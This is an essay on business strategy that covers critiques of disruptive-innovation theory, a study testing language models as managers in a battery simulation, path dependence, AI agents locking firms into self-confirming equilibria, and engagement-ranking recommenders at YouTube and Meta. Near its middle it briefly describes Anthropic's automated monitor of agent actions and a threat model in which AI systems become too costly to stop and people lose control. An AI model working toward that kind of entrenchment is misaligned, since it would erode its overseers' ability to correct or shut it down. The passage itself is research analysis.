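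The theory of resource allocation depends more on the third element than on the second. In 47 cases, experts accepted that the established firm could have responded. Some of these firms may have starved a promising project of resources, while others may have judged correctly that they would make more money elsewhere. One researcher told King and Baatartogtokh that managers "on average" make the right choices, because firms with suitable capabilities tend to adopt the innovation and weaker ones get what they can from the old business.

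The theory also produced a wrong forecast about the disk drive industry, where it originated. Christensen and Bower warned in the 1990s that firms that ignored 1.8-inch drives would lose to newcomers. Gary Marks, a marketing executive at Conner, disagreed, and they replied that he was making the mistake they had described. Manufacturers later stopped making 1.8-inch drives, while 2.5-inch and 3.5-inch drives came to dominate.

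The historian Jill Lepore objected in her *New Yorker* article *The Disruption Machine* (2014) that Christensen had hand-picked his cases and judged success and failure by doubtful standards. She pointed out that Seagate, one of his main examples, was the largest disk-drive maker in 1997. An expert whom King and Baatartogtokh interviewed agreed with Christensen that Seagate had overlooked the 3.5-inch drive and temporarily lost its lead, but found that Seagate and its rivals usually responded well to such threats.

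Christensen answered that his later books and articles had already dealt with Lepore's points. He told critics who found little statistical support for the theory that their measures were too blunt and that careful case studies would confirm it. King and Baatartogtokh chose to interview experts on each case partly because of this argument. In 2006, Christensen clarified that he assumed firms should maximise shareholder value, not market share. On that assumption, a firm that lost a market may still have acted sensibly.

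Christensen, McDonald and colleagues (2018) complained in *Disruptive Innovation* that people now call almost any threat disruptive. They counted 66,773 general-interest articles that used the theory's terms between 1993 and 2016, but only 133 academic articles in management. They also described how exceptions had improved the theory. For instance, some newspapers invested heavily in digital media once their leaders saw it as a threat, but old habits still held them back. One newspaper that set up a separate venture from the start kept its lead. Such a unit can look for its own customers and doesn't have to meet the parent firm's usual tests.

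These revisions make the theory more accurate but also harder to refute, since supporters can attribute a firm's survival to its separate unit and its failure to its focus on current customers. Danneels's *Disruptive Technology Reconsidered* (2004) had already questioned how to define a disruptive technology and whether the theory could be used to make predictions. The evidence shows that serving current customers can starve a new business of resources, but there is no good estimate of how often this happens.

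### Language models as battery managers

Christensen and his Harvard colleague Willy Shih turned the theory into a teaching simulation called Back Bay Battery. *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) used it to test 34 language models. The player manages a battery company for eight years. At the start, an established battery technology brings in about 80 per cent of revenue and a new one, the supercapacitor, about 20 per cent.

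Each year, the player forecasts sales, sets prices and divides a research budget between the two technologies. The budget can't exceed 3 per cent of forecast revenue, which is never enough to fund everything. Around the fourth year, foreign competition reduces sales of the old batteries whatever the player does. The supercapacitor needs several years of focused research before many customers want it, but then its sales can grow very fast. Players who ignore it can make good profits but leave the company weaker, while those who move too early run out of money.

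The simulation also dismisses players who perform badly. In the standard version, this happens if sales fall 50 per cent short of the forecast in one year or more than 20 per cent short in more than three years, or if the division loses money three years in a row.

Many models' training data probably included material about Back Bay Battery, so Allen and McDonald renamed the company, its technologies and its customers. They tested six models to check that the renaming worked. Four could explain the original simulation and how to win it, but none could give useful advice about the renamed version.

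Their score gave equal weight to total profit, total revenue and final-year revenue from the new technology. Each measure was scaled from 0 for the worst result in the data to 1 for the best. For comparison, they used the first attempts of 249 MBA students, who earned an average total profit of $62.1 million on revenue of about $1.3 billion.

The early models, such as GPT-3.5, did much worse than the students. Several models from late 2024 and early 2025 beat the students' average. OpenAI's o3-mini came first, followed by o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. But the most advanced models of mid to late 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, scored below both the students and some older, lighter models. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made high profits but had low total revenue and very little revenue from the new technology.

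GPT-5's written reason for stopping research on the new technology was "long lead times and poor fit with current market requirements". Seagate's marketing staff could have written the same about the 3.5-inch drive. But GPT-5 had no customer relationships or career to protect, so pressure from customers can't be the whole explanation. Allen and McDonald suggest that developers may have trained the newer models so heavily for subjects such as coding and science that the models handle uncertainty less well, but did not test this.

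The comparison with the students also needs caution. They were taking a course that covered disruption, which probably led them to expect a new technology to take over. They did the exercise at home, and some of the later students may have used AI despite instructions not to.

### Did the instructions cause the preference?

In their standard instructions, Allen and McDonald asked only for decisions based on the information provided, so a model could reasonably have treated profit as the goal. They therefore ran the test again with instructions to maximise revenue from the new technology while keeping the existing business profitable.

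| Version | Lighter models such as o3-mini | Advanced models of mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instructions, dismissal possible | Best scores, above the students | Below the students |
| Instructions to favour the new technology | Much worse, because they overspent on it and lost their jobs early | Slightly better, but still behind the lighter models' standard results |
| Standard instructions, no dismissal | Mostly still ahead, but o3-mini fell back | High profit, little revenue from the new technology |

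The new instructions helped the advanced models a little, so an unclear goal was probably part of the problem. But they made o3-mini neglect the business that paid for its research. A company that told its agents to invest in the future could get either result, depending on the model it used.

The version without dismissal weakens the claim that the best models were better at anticipating the future. In the standard version, o3-mini had often invested very little in the new technology. It did well largely because its cautious pricing made dismissal less likely. When Allen and McDonald removed that risk, o3-mini lost its advantage and GPT-5.2, a newer model from December 2025, ranked first. GPT-5 and o3 still favoured the old business, so the dismissal rules don't fully explain their preference.

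### Who decides what counts as success?

The ranking of the runs depends on the weights in the score. Suppose one run gets 0.9 for profit, 0.4 for revenue and 0.1 for the new technology, and another gets 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6. With equal weights, the second run scores higher, at 0.57 against 0.47. If profit counts for 60 per cent and the other two for 20 per cent each, the first scores higher, at 0.64 against 0.54.

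Even equal weights favour growth, because two of the three measures tend to rise together. Among the models' runs, total revenue and final-year revenue from the new technology had a correlation of 0.76, even after Allen and McDonald removed the overlap between them. Profit had a correlation of only 0.20 with revenue from the new technology. An owner who wanted to sell the company's assets after eight years might have preferred GPT-5's results to those of some higher-scoring models. Allen and McDonald acknowledge that the score is sensitive to its weights and advise reading it alongside the separate results.

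The simulation also assumes much of what critics of the theory dispute. It is programmed so that the old business declines and the new one takes off after enough investment. Refusing to invest is therefore a mistake in the simulation, although a manager who refused to invest in 1.8-inch drives was right. McDonald co-wrote the 2018 defence of the theory with Christensen, so the test doesn't come from a neutral group. A fairer test would include some simulations in which the new technology fails, and players wouldn't know beforehand which ones those were.

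*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) makes a related objection, that a simulation can't test foresight about an uncertain future because its payoffs are known. It instead used a forecasting tournament with 30 real technology ventures that were raising money from the public. According to the University of Michigan's *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures*, the best models were better than 346 managers at predicting which ventures would raise the most. This suggests that models can recognise a promising new business. It doesn't show that they would fund one at the expense of current profits, since the ventures already existed and the models didn't have to give up anything to rank them.

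### Newer models and real firms

All the leading models in Allen and McDonald's study now have successors. Their public results page, *BBB Benchmark*, still showed the decline in March 2026, but no published run seems to include a model released that year. GPT-5.2 came first in the version without dismissal, which is a reason not to assume that the decline continued. In the vending simulation, a newer model, Claude Opus 5, moved into wholesaling without being prompted. But wholesaling could become profitable within the simulated year, whereas the supercapacitor required years of spending first.

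A real firm also differs from the simulation in ways that could strengthen or weaken the preference for current business. An agent that plans research for a real battery maker would probably read sales records, customer requests and complaints. Nearly all of this material comes from current customers, so the agent could repeat the Seagate marketing staff's mistake even if its model didn't favor current business. But a firm's leaders could set aside part of the research budget for the new technology and give the agent only the rest. The models in the simulation controlled the whole budget, so the results don't show how well this would work.

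## How do past operating choices become hard to reverse?

The battery maker's leaders might set aside money for a new business, but the money helps only if the firm can still build one. Years of serving one kind of customer influence whom a firm hires, what equipment it owns and what its staff consider good work. As a result, a firm can lose the ability to change course without anyone deciding to give it up.

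### When a strength gets in the way

Dorothy Leonard-Barton, then at Harvard Business School, used the term "core rigidity" for a strength that obstructs change. AcaWiki's *Core capabilities and core rigidities* summarises her 1992 study of 20 projects to develop new products or production processes at Ford, Hewlett-Packard, Chaparral Steel and two unnamed firms. She divided a firm's capability into skills, technical systems, managerial systems and values. Each of these can help a project that suits the firm's past and hinder one that doesn't.

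Suppose the espresso firm spends ten successful years equipping hotels, then tries to sell small machines online.

| Dimension | How it helps the hotel business | How it hinders the online shop |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | Technicians can fit large machines into any kitchen | Nobody knows how to sell a cheap machine to a stranger |
| Technical systems | The ordering software handles contracts for 50 machines | One machine needs as much paperwork as 50 |
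| Managerial systems | Salespeople earn commission on large contracts | A good salesperson who moves to the shop earns less |
| Values | Staff take pride in visiting every customer | Staff think a customer whom nobody visits is badly served |

The managing director could change the commission in a month, but changing what her staff take pride in would take longer. Open University's *Core rigidities* quotes Leonard-Barton's explanation that such strengths grow from "an accumulation of activities and decisions" that favour one kind of knowledge over others. While conditions stay the same, managers see only the benefits. Leonard-Barton also thought that development projects could show a firm where it needed to change.

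Twenty cases can show how strengths obstruct change, but not how often they do. Nearly 3,000 works cited the study in its first 18 years, but according to AcaWiki, most did so only to acknowledge that capabilities have a downside. Huang and Fukushima (2016), in *Core Rigidities of Knowledge Set in Product Development*, also observe that later researchers paid little attention to the four dimensions. The number of citations is therefore weak evidence that the study's findings hold elsewhere.

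### How an early lead grows

Economists explain some irreversible choices by path dependence, a process in which early events determine which of several possible outcomes prevails. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models two technologies that each become more useful as more people adopt them. *Path dependence* explains that railway gauges work this way because a gauge is more useful to a railway if connecting lines use it too.

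In Arthur's model, adopters have different preferences and arrive in random order. In a company version, departments choose between AI agents from suppliers A and B as their old software expires. A department gets 10 points of value from the agent it prefers and 7.5 from the other. Each agent is worth one more point for every department already using it, because colleagues can share instructions and fixes.

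| Department | Prefers | Value of A | Value of B | Chooses | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10 | 7.5 | A | 1 |
| 2 | B | 8.5 | 10 | B | 0 |
| 3 | A | 11 | 8.5 | A | 1 |
| 4 | A | 12 | 8.5 | A | 2 |
| 5 | B | 10.5 | 11 | B | 1 |
| 6 | A | 13 | 9.5 | A | 2 |
| 7 | A | 14 | 9.5 | A | 3 |
| 8 | B | 12.5 | 12 | A | 4 |

Once option A leads option B by three departments, every later department chooses A, even if it prefers B. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* treats the lead as a random walk that ends when either option gets far enough ahead. If each new department is equally likely to prefer A or B, A's chance of winning is one half at the start, two-thirds when it leads by one, and five-sixths when it leads by two. The first department's choice matters more than the eighth's because one option may already lead by three before the eighth department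 chooses.

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) shows that the winning technology may be the worse one. Suppose technology A is initially worth 10 points to every department and B is worth 7.5, but each adoption of A adds one point to its value, while each adoption of B adds two. The first department chooses A, and all the others follow. The eleventh gets 20 points from A, but would have got 27.5 from B if the first ten had chosen it. A subsidy of just over 2.5 points would have persuaded the first department to choose B, whereas the eleventh would need more than 12.5.

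In Arthur's model, adopters choose independently, but a company's leaders can move every department at once. His 1983 paper describes an imaginary island where drivers may use either side of the road. Once most drivers keep to one side, small incentives won't get individual drivers to switch, but a government can order everyone to switch, as Sweden's did in 1967. Arthur also assumes that nobody controls the technologies or their prices, whereas AI suppliers set prices and can discount heavily to win the first few departments.

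### From a choice to a lock-in

Writers often use "path dependence" to mean little more than "the past matters". Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch (2009), in *Organizational Path Dependence*, found more than 80 papers in three leading journals that referred to it, mostly as a metaphor. They proposed a stricter account with three phases. In the preformation phase, an organisation has many options, though its habits and culture already favour some of them. A choice then sets off a self-reinforcing process. During the formation phase, this process makes the same choice more attractive each time and narrows the alternatives. In the lock-in phase, the organisation keeps repeating the choice even when something better is available.

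They doubt that the first step in an organisation is usually small or random, as it is in Arthur's model. They also argue that money isn't the only thing that reinforces a choice. People may repeat it because they dislike uncertainty, notice only what confirms their views or want to protect their power.

The espresso firm's rental business had reached the formation phase by December, because its stock, contract and sales routine all favoured more rentals. But the firm could still leave the business cheaply, so it wasn't locked in.

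### How often is lock-in costly?

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis think costly lock-in is rarely proved. Their 1995 critique, which *Path Dependence Versus Institutionalization* describes as harsh, makes a useful distinction. History may select one of several equally good outcomes, such as driving on the right, or produce an outcome that people later regret but could not have foreseen. Neither shows that anyone chose badly given what they knew. Showing that requires evidence that a better alternative was known and worth the cost of switching, and Liebowitz and Margolis found hardly any convincing cases.

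The usual example of a choice that became hard to reverse is the QWERTY keyboard, which supposedly survived against faster layouts. Liebowitz and Margolis pointed out that much of the evidence for the Dvorak layout, QWERTY's best-known rival, came from a wartime US Navy study in which its inventor, August Dvorak, may have taken part. A government test in 1956 found no advantage in retraining typists to use Dvorak.

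The same test applies inside a firm. Suppose a new ordering system would save €40,000 a year for six years, or €240,000 in total. If it would cost €300,000, keeping the old system is sensible, even if buying the old one was a mistake. If it would cost €150,000, keeping the old system wastes €90,000, and someone has to explain why no manager made the switch. Sydow and colleagues can answer that the managers' status may depend on the old system. That is plausible, but a researcher has to show it, since a practice can also last for years because it works.

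### Forecasts that confirm themselves

A firm can also get stuck because it never learns what its alternatives are worth. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy*, a mathematical model published in *Strategy Science* in 2026, examines an industry in which every firm lets an AI agent choose its business model. Each agent has a list of possible business models, which may number in the trillions, and a list of results it can record. It forecasts the results of each business model and recommends the one with the highest expected value. It then corrects its forecasts, but it sees results only for the business model it tried.

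The paper proves that such a market eventually comes close to a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each agent makes the best choice according to its own forecasts, and what happens to the firm remains consistent with those forecasts. An agent's forecasts for business models it never tries can stay wrong indefinitely.

The paper illustrates this with two firms that sell the same product. The price is 100 minus their combined output, and each unit costs 10 to make. Each agent can choose a low, medium or high output. This table leaves out the random noise that the paper adds to prices.

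| Output | Profit the agent first expects | Actual profit if the rival's output is low |
|---|---|---|
| 22.5 | 837 | 1,013 |
| 30 | 778 | 1,125 |
| 45 | 534 | 1,013 |

Both agents start with the low output because it has the highest forecast. Each earns 1,013, more than it expected, so it has even less reason to change. Neither finds out that the medium output would earn it 1,125. The price stays at 55, the price a monopolist would charge, although the agents have neither communicated nor threatened each other. By contrast, the pricing programs that Calvano and colleagues simulated kept prices high by learning to retaliate.

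The medium output isn't better for the two firms together, however. If both switched to it, the price would fall to 40 and each would earn 900. The result also depends on the first forecasts. If both agents had initially expected 934 from the medium output, they would have started there, earned about 900 and not tried the low output, which they expected to earn 837. The first forecasts have much the same effect as the first departments in Arthur's model.

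The paper considers three settings. In one, the agents' lists include every result that can occur. In another, the market produces results missing from the lists, and the agents add them. In both, the market settles near a self-confirming equilibrium, often long before the agents have tried most of their options. In the third, a human manager can add a business model that the agent could not have built from the information it had. This restarts the learning, and the market eventually settles again.

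A firm in such an equilibrium stops adding to the set of business models it uses, but it need not look stagnant. If its business model is to research and launch new products, it may still launch successful ones every year.

### Why managers may leave it alone

A manager who could disturb the equilibrium may have good reason not to. Suppose the firm's present course is worth €100 million. A search for a more efficient business model would cost €2 million and have an even chance of success. The new model would save €3 million a year, which is worth €30 million at the firm's discount rate. She thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the market stays comfortable and a 20 per cent chance that competition becomes fierce, which the paper's formula counts as a loss of €30 million. The expected gain from a successful search is therefore €18 million. After allowing for the chance of failure and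 the two years before the market settles, that gain is worth about €7.3 million today.

She must weigh this against €2 million for the search, perhaps €1 million for rivals' retaliation and €9.5 million in earnings lost while the market settles. These total €12.5 million, so she leaves the agent alone. If the present course were worth only €20 million, the lost earnings would be €1.9 million and the search would be worthwhile. She therefore has less reason to question the agent's choices when they are more profitable, because she would lose more earnings by changing them.

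The formula probably exaggerates her reluctance, because it assumes the firm earns nothing during the two years. If the firm kept 60 per cent of its earnings, the loss would be €3.8 million and she would go ahead. The paper also predicts that firms with cheap capital, such as utilities and state-backed companies, will be more willing to experiment, but it gives no data to support this.

### Do the assumptions hold?

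The firms in the model carry out every recommendation. "Emergent Strategy and the Delegation of Operations to AI" states that no AI system is known to be used as a complete strategist. A manager who sometimes overrides the agent gives it information it would otherwise lack. In the two-firm example, a few rounds at the medium output would show that the forecast of 778 was much too low. A firm in the model uses one business model at a time, but a firm with 1,000 branches could try another in 20 of them. Such trials would work less well where the result depends on how rivals respond to the whole firm.

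The model also assumes that the same choices always have the same chances of producing each result. In a real market, customers and technology change, and accurate forecasts become inaccurate. An agent might then try something new, or it might keep adjusting its forecasts for the old business model.

The most disputed assumption is that only people can notice that their list of options is incomplete and look for what is missing. The paper supports this partly with 2023 research in which AI systems did far worse than people on ARC, a set of visual puzzles with unfamiliar rules. That evidence is out of date. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) that the model scored 97.5 per cent on the first version. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), it reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the third version with the standard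 software set-up and 99.9 per cent with one that used features designed by OpenAI. People can solve every environment in that version.

These scores weaken the argument, but they don't show that agents can do what the paper reserves for people. Someone solving a puzzle knows there is something to find, while a manager has to suspect it unprompted. Claude Opus 5's move into wholesaling in the vending simulation is more relevant, although the simulation already allowed trade with rivals.

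According to a note in the paper, the main result doesn't require people to have a unique ability. A person only has to know something the agent doesn't, and in many firms only people are allowed to change what the agent can propose. If an agent could add its own options, it might escape the equilibrium without help. Some tested models showed a preference for existing business, which could make escape harder.

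Human organisations had the same problem before they delegated operations to AI, though delegation may bring it on faster. The paper cites research on managers who invested too little in improving their processes because they learned only from what they had tried.

### Skills, processes and suppliers

Firms can also become committed to AI itself, and the best-measured reason is that staff can lose the skill to work without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one potentially precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so differences in patients or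 workload may explain part of the fall.

Some skills may fade faster than others. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). After years of automation, the pilots could still mostly control the aircraft by hand, but many struggled to keep track of its position and work out what to do next. If management is similar, people who stop making purchases may still know how to place an order but no longer know which machines the firm should own. The study does not show how quickly practice would restore lost skills.

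The cost of reversal is harder to measure for rebuilt processes. The automated monitor at Anthropic checked more than a billion agent actions in a month. At ten seconds per action, people would need about 2.8 million hours to check that many, which is a month's work for more than 17,000 full-time staff. Anthropic could return to human checking only by running far fewer agents. This estimate shows the scale of the checking but doesn't measure the cost of returning to human checkers.

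Delegating operations to AI could either increase or reduce a firm's dependence on its supplier. Firms can give most current agents instructions in ordinary language, which should make them easier to replace than custom-built software. But agents with identical instructions can behave differently, as the vending simulations showed, so a firm that changes supplier has to test how the new agent sets prices, makes purchases and treats customers. There seems to be no good measurement of how much this costs.

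*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) forecasts that competition will force firms to rely on AI, which will then set a pace that only more AI can match. It expects people to lose the skills to take over and the systems to become too expensive to stop, an outcome close to what other writers call gradual disempowerment. The paper compares these systems to electricity grids, which nobody can shut down without enormous cost, but it offers no data on how far such dependence has gone. The comparison supports the claim that AI systems could become too expensive to stop, but not that people would lose control of them, since people who can't do without electricity still decide where to build power stations.

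## Did engagement-optimising recommenders change what platforms set out to do?

Social media companies have run their main operation on software for well over a decade. Their recommenders, the programs that choose which posts or videos each user sees next, make billions of choices a day, too many for any workforce to take over. Most of these programs optimise for engagement, meaning what users do with the content, such as clicking, commenting or continuing to watch. YouTube and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, have both changed a great deal while relying on recommenders, and lawsuits have made public an unusual amount about what their leaders wanted at the time.

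### How a recommender ranks posts

A recommender first predicts how likely a user is to take various actions on each available post. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) report in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that in April 2023 Twitter's recommender predicted ten kinds of action, including replying, reposting and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. Recommenders typically multiply each probability by a weight, add the results to get a score for the post, and show the highest-scoring posts first.

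Engineers never see most of the posts, but they choose the actions and the weights. In this invented example, changing one weight reverses the order of two posts.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score if each counts 1 | Score if a comment counts 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 20% | 1% | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Angry post about a local election | 5% | 3% | 0.08 | 0.95 |

Whoever raised the weight may have wanted more conversation and never thought about anger.

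Users then respond to what they see, and the company retrains the program on their responses. Creators, the people and firms that make the content, copy whatever did well. Suppose a fifth of all posts are angry, the program shows each angry post to twice as many people as a calm one, and creators each month match the mix that people saw the month before. Angry posts rise from 20 per cent to 33 per cent after one month and 80 per cent after four, although the two-to-one ratio never changes. Real creators adapt less mechanically, and some users would leave, but a ranking rule can change which posts exist as well as the order in which people see them.

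### YouTube moves from clicks to hours

Before 2012, YouTube recommended videos that attracted clicks, so creators learned to attract them, often with suggestive or misleading preview images. In 2012, YouTube said it would favour videos that led people to watch for longer, counting the whole visit and not just the next video. In a second notice, YouTube dated the change in its suggestions to March and announced that search would follow the same rule. Tubular Labs' *What Is YouTube Watch Time?* dates the search change to October.

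YouTube made this change deliberately, with the stated aim of becoming the most important medium in more people's lives. People were watching more than 4 billion hours of YouTube a month, but the average household watched several hours of television a day. YouTube also expected longer viewing to bring its partners more revenue. But the problem it was correcting, misleading previews, had emerged from its previous measure without anyone at YouTube intending it.

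Accounts of the first results conflict. YouTube reported that total viewing time rose immediately. Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* reported that views had fallen back to about their level of a year earlier and that total viewing time had fallen too. Softpedia seems to have inferred the fall in viewing time from the fall in views. By its own figures, average viewing time per video had risen from 3.39 minutes in January to 3.95 minutes, so total viewing time would have fallen only if views had dropped by more than 14 per cent.

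Creators began to adapt immediately. Some made shorter videos so that more viewers would reach the end, while others made longer ones to collect more minutes. YouTube told both groups that they had misunderstood the formula and should make videos that people wanted to watch. But creators could see only their own results, so they had to keep guessing what the program rewarded.

YouTube's leaders then set a watch-time target of a billion hours a day by 2016, more than seven times the 2012 figure. According to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*, YouTube said watch time had grown by 50 per cent a year since the change. Fortune (2019) reported that the company used such measures to guide most business and technical decisions, including how it paid staff and built the recommender. Watch time had therefore become part of YouTube's structural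 context, and employees could work towards it every day without considering its purpose.

YouTube argued in 2012 that if people watched more, they were happier with what they found. This reasoning made surrogation, or treating a measure as the goal itself, easy to fall into and hard to notice, because any increase in watch time counted as evidence that the company was serving its purpose. Critics inside and outside the company told Fortune that watch time rewarded outlandish and offensive videos. By 2019 YouTube was working on a measure of "quality watch time", but had not settled how it would work. Tubular Labs, which sells data on online video, says that YouTube now also uses viewer surveys, likes and shares.

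At a trial in Los Angeles in February 2026, the YouTube engineering executive Cristos Goodrow testified that the site "is not designed to maximise time" but to give people the most value, according to The Straits Times' *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value, not addiction*. His testimony, given in defence of his employer, is hard to reconcile with the 2012 announcement unless YouTube has since changed its aim or still regards time as the best evidence of value.

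YouTube's leaders chose each measure themselves and replaced one when they disliked its results. But they did not decide what kind of video each measure would encourage, and they found out only after creators had started making it.

### Facebook's points for conversation

Facebook's leaders also began by aiming to increase the time users spent on the platform. Eastern Eye's *Zuckerberg denies targeting teens* describes emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, set targets for double-digit percentage increases.

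In January 2018 he announced a different aim. Facebook would favour "meaningful social interactions", and he expected people to spend less time on it as a result. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* used internal documents from Frances Haugen, a former employee, to describe how Facebook scored these interactions. A like was worth one point, a reaction such as an angry face five, and a substantial comment 30. With these weights for likes and comments, the angry post in the example above comes first.

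According to the *Journal*, Facebook's researchers found that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage and sensational material because it now did better. One Polish party's team estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from 50 to 80 per cent. This resembles the hypothetical loop of angry posts and imitation, except that the party's staff knew what they were doing and told Facebook they disliked it.

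The angrier feed was emergent at first. Facebook's leaders had said they intended the opposite, and neither they nor the software wrote the posts. The documents also suggest a second motive for the change, since comments and shares had been falling during 2017. The result is harder to call emergent after the researchers had reported it. Facebook applied a correction to political and health content in 2020. But an internal memo recorded that Zuckerberg would not extend it if this materially reduced the score for meaningful interactions, so from then on he was accepting a known effect to protect that score.

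Haugen chose which documents to copy, so the documents may overstate how much the weights mattered relative to everything else that made politics angrier in those years. The Polish estimate is one team's impression of its own work.

### TikTok and the retreat of friends' posts

The next change moved Facebook and Instagram away from friends' posts and towards suggested videos. The best evidence is *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), decided by the US District Court for the District of Columbia. The commission, which enforces American competition law, accused Meta of holding a monopoly in social networking among friends. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta on 18 November 2025, partly because its apps had moved so far in this direction that they now competed with TikTok and YouTube.

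| Americans' use of the apps | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time spent viewing friends' content, January 2025 | 17% | 7% |
| Change in that share over about two years | Down by almost a quarter | Down by more than a third |
| Change in the share spent on Reels | More than doubled | More than tripled |

Reels are short videos from strangers, which a recommender picks for each user. The figures come from Meta's own exhibits, and low numbers helped its defence. The decline is not in doubt, though, because the commission itself complained that users were seeing less from their friends. The shares also measure only viewing. The court found that people increasingly send things to friends in private messages, so they may keep in touch through the apps more than the table suggests.

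The pressure came from TikTok, which arrived in the United States in 2018 with a feed based on users' interests instead of their friends. Meta estimated in 2021 that Facebook users who had downloaded TikTok spent 17 to 26 per cent less time on Facebook as a result. India's ban on TikTok in 2020 provides a rough test of how much this competition mattered. Nine months later, Indians were spending over 60 per cent more time on Facebook, while a comparison group built from other countries showed no change. Time on Instagram rose by 150 per cent, against about 25 per cent in the comparison group. Instagram introduced Reels in the same year, which may explain part of that gap.

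Meta's response was deliberate. It added Reels to Instagram in 2020 and to Facebook in 2021, and Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified that his team built them into every tab of the app. Reels carried fewer ads than the rest of the feed, so Meta knew the move would reduce its revenue in the short term. Meta pushed a product that promised less money than its main business, which Seagate had declined to do. Meta's leaders also drove their new strategy from the beginning, while Intel's recognised theirs only once it had largely formed.

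Meta's experiments encouraged its shift from friends' content to Reels. When it gave Reels to most Instagram users and withheld them from a control group, those with Reels spent 48 per cent more time on the app. By contrast, when Facebook showed some users 20 per cent more of their friends' content and others 20 per cent less, time spent hardly changed in either group.

Some of the change still happened without anyone at Meta planning it. The US District Court for the District of Columbia lists several causes outside the company's control, including cheaper mobile data, group chats, and friend lists that were outdated after ten years. Above all, people were posting less in public. An internal Instagram presentation said the ranking program was unlikely to have caused the decline in friends' content, and concluded that the app was running out of such posts to show.

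That conclusion may understate the program's role in the decline. Suppose a woman used to get 30 likes on a holiday photo and now gets five, because her friends' feeds are full of videos. She may stop posting, and Instagram will then have fewer friends' posts to show. An experiment that briefly changes what people see cannot detect this, because it doesn't track what their friends post in later years. The court's evidence doesn't show how much of the decline happened this way.

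Whether Meta changed what it set out to do depends on what its original aim was. If Facebook was meant to connect friends, the aim has changed, because it now does something quite different for most of the time Americans spend on it. Zuckerberg's early targets suggest that the aim was to hold people's attention and sell advertising, in which case only the means have changed, and Meta learned from the recommender and TikTok that friends had never been essential to the business. Time spent isn't the final goal either, because Meta shows ads to earn money even though Facebook users who saw none in one experiment spent 7 per cent more time there.

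### What people watch and what they say they want

Judge Boasberg noted that users tell Meta in surveys that they want more posts from friends, but he gave more weight to what they do. He concluded from the experiments with Reels and friends' posts that Meta was giving its customers what they wanted. This is a common defence of engagement ranking, and it assumes that people spend time on what they value.

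Milli and colleagues tested that assumption on Twitter in February 2023 with 806 American users. The researchers used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the ranking program would have shown each person. They also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated the tweets in random order. The table gives the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely ratings normally vary. If ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would mean the average tweet chosen by the program was angrier than about 68 per cent of the newest ones.

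| What participants rated | Program's choices compared with the newest tweets |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| How the reader felt about the opposing side afterwards | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
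| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's own tests had found that ranking by engagement made people spend more time on the site, so the ranking was working as intended. Users also liked its selections slightly better overall. But the political tweets it selected were angrier than the newest political tweets, and users wanted them less. The comparison used accounts that users had chosen to follow, so their choice of accounts cannot explain the difference.

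Ranking by what people say they want could also change a platform in ways its leaders did not intend. When the researchers re-sorted the roughly 20 tweets by each user's stated preferences, anger and partisanship fell, mostly because tweets from the other political side disappeared, along with attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on opponents stayed about as common. A platform that replaced engagement with surveys might therefore become calmer but more one-sided.

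The audit covers one program at one point in time, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users overall. It also measures reactions only to single tweets. Milli and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which found that ranking had no significant effect on hostility between political groups over up to three months. That experiment could not measure the effect of creators changing what they make, which is how the Polish party's feed got angrier.

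These results weaken the judge's inference but don't refute it. People may say they want their friends' news because it sounds better than admitting they like strangers' videos. But on Twitter, at least, what people spent time on differed from what they said they wanted when it came to politics, and a company that measured only time spent would not detect the difference.

### What the 2026 trials revealed about goals

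Goodrow testified in the trial of a case brought by a 20-year-old woman who blamed Instagram and YouTube for harming her mental health. In March the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million in damages, with Meta responsible for 70 per cent (Hindustan Times, *Meta, YouTube negligence*). In June the judge was still considering requests to overturn the verdict or hold a new trial (MyNewsLA, *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether in Addiction Liability Case*, 2026).

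The case produced direct evidence of how Meta set its goals. Block and Sulkin (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg’s Courtroom Reckoning*, report that Mosseri once made teenagers' total time on Instagram a company goal. Zuckerberg acknowledged past goals of this kind but testified that he no longer tries to maximise time spent. He described the present focus as "utility and value" (Duffy, Delouya and Miracle, 2026, *Takeaways*).

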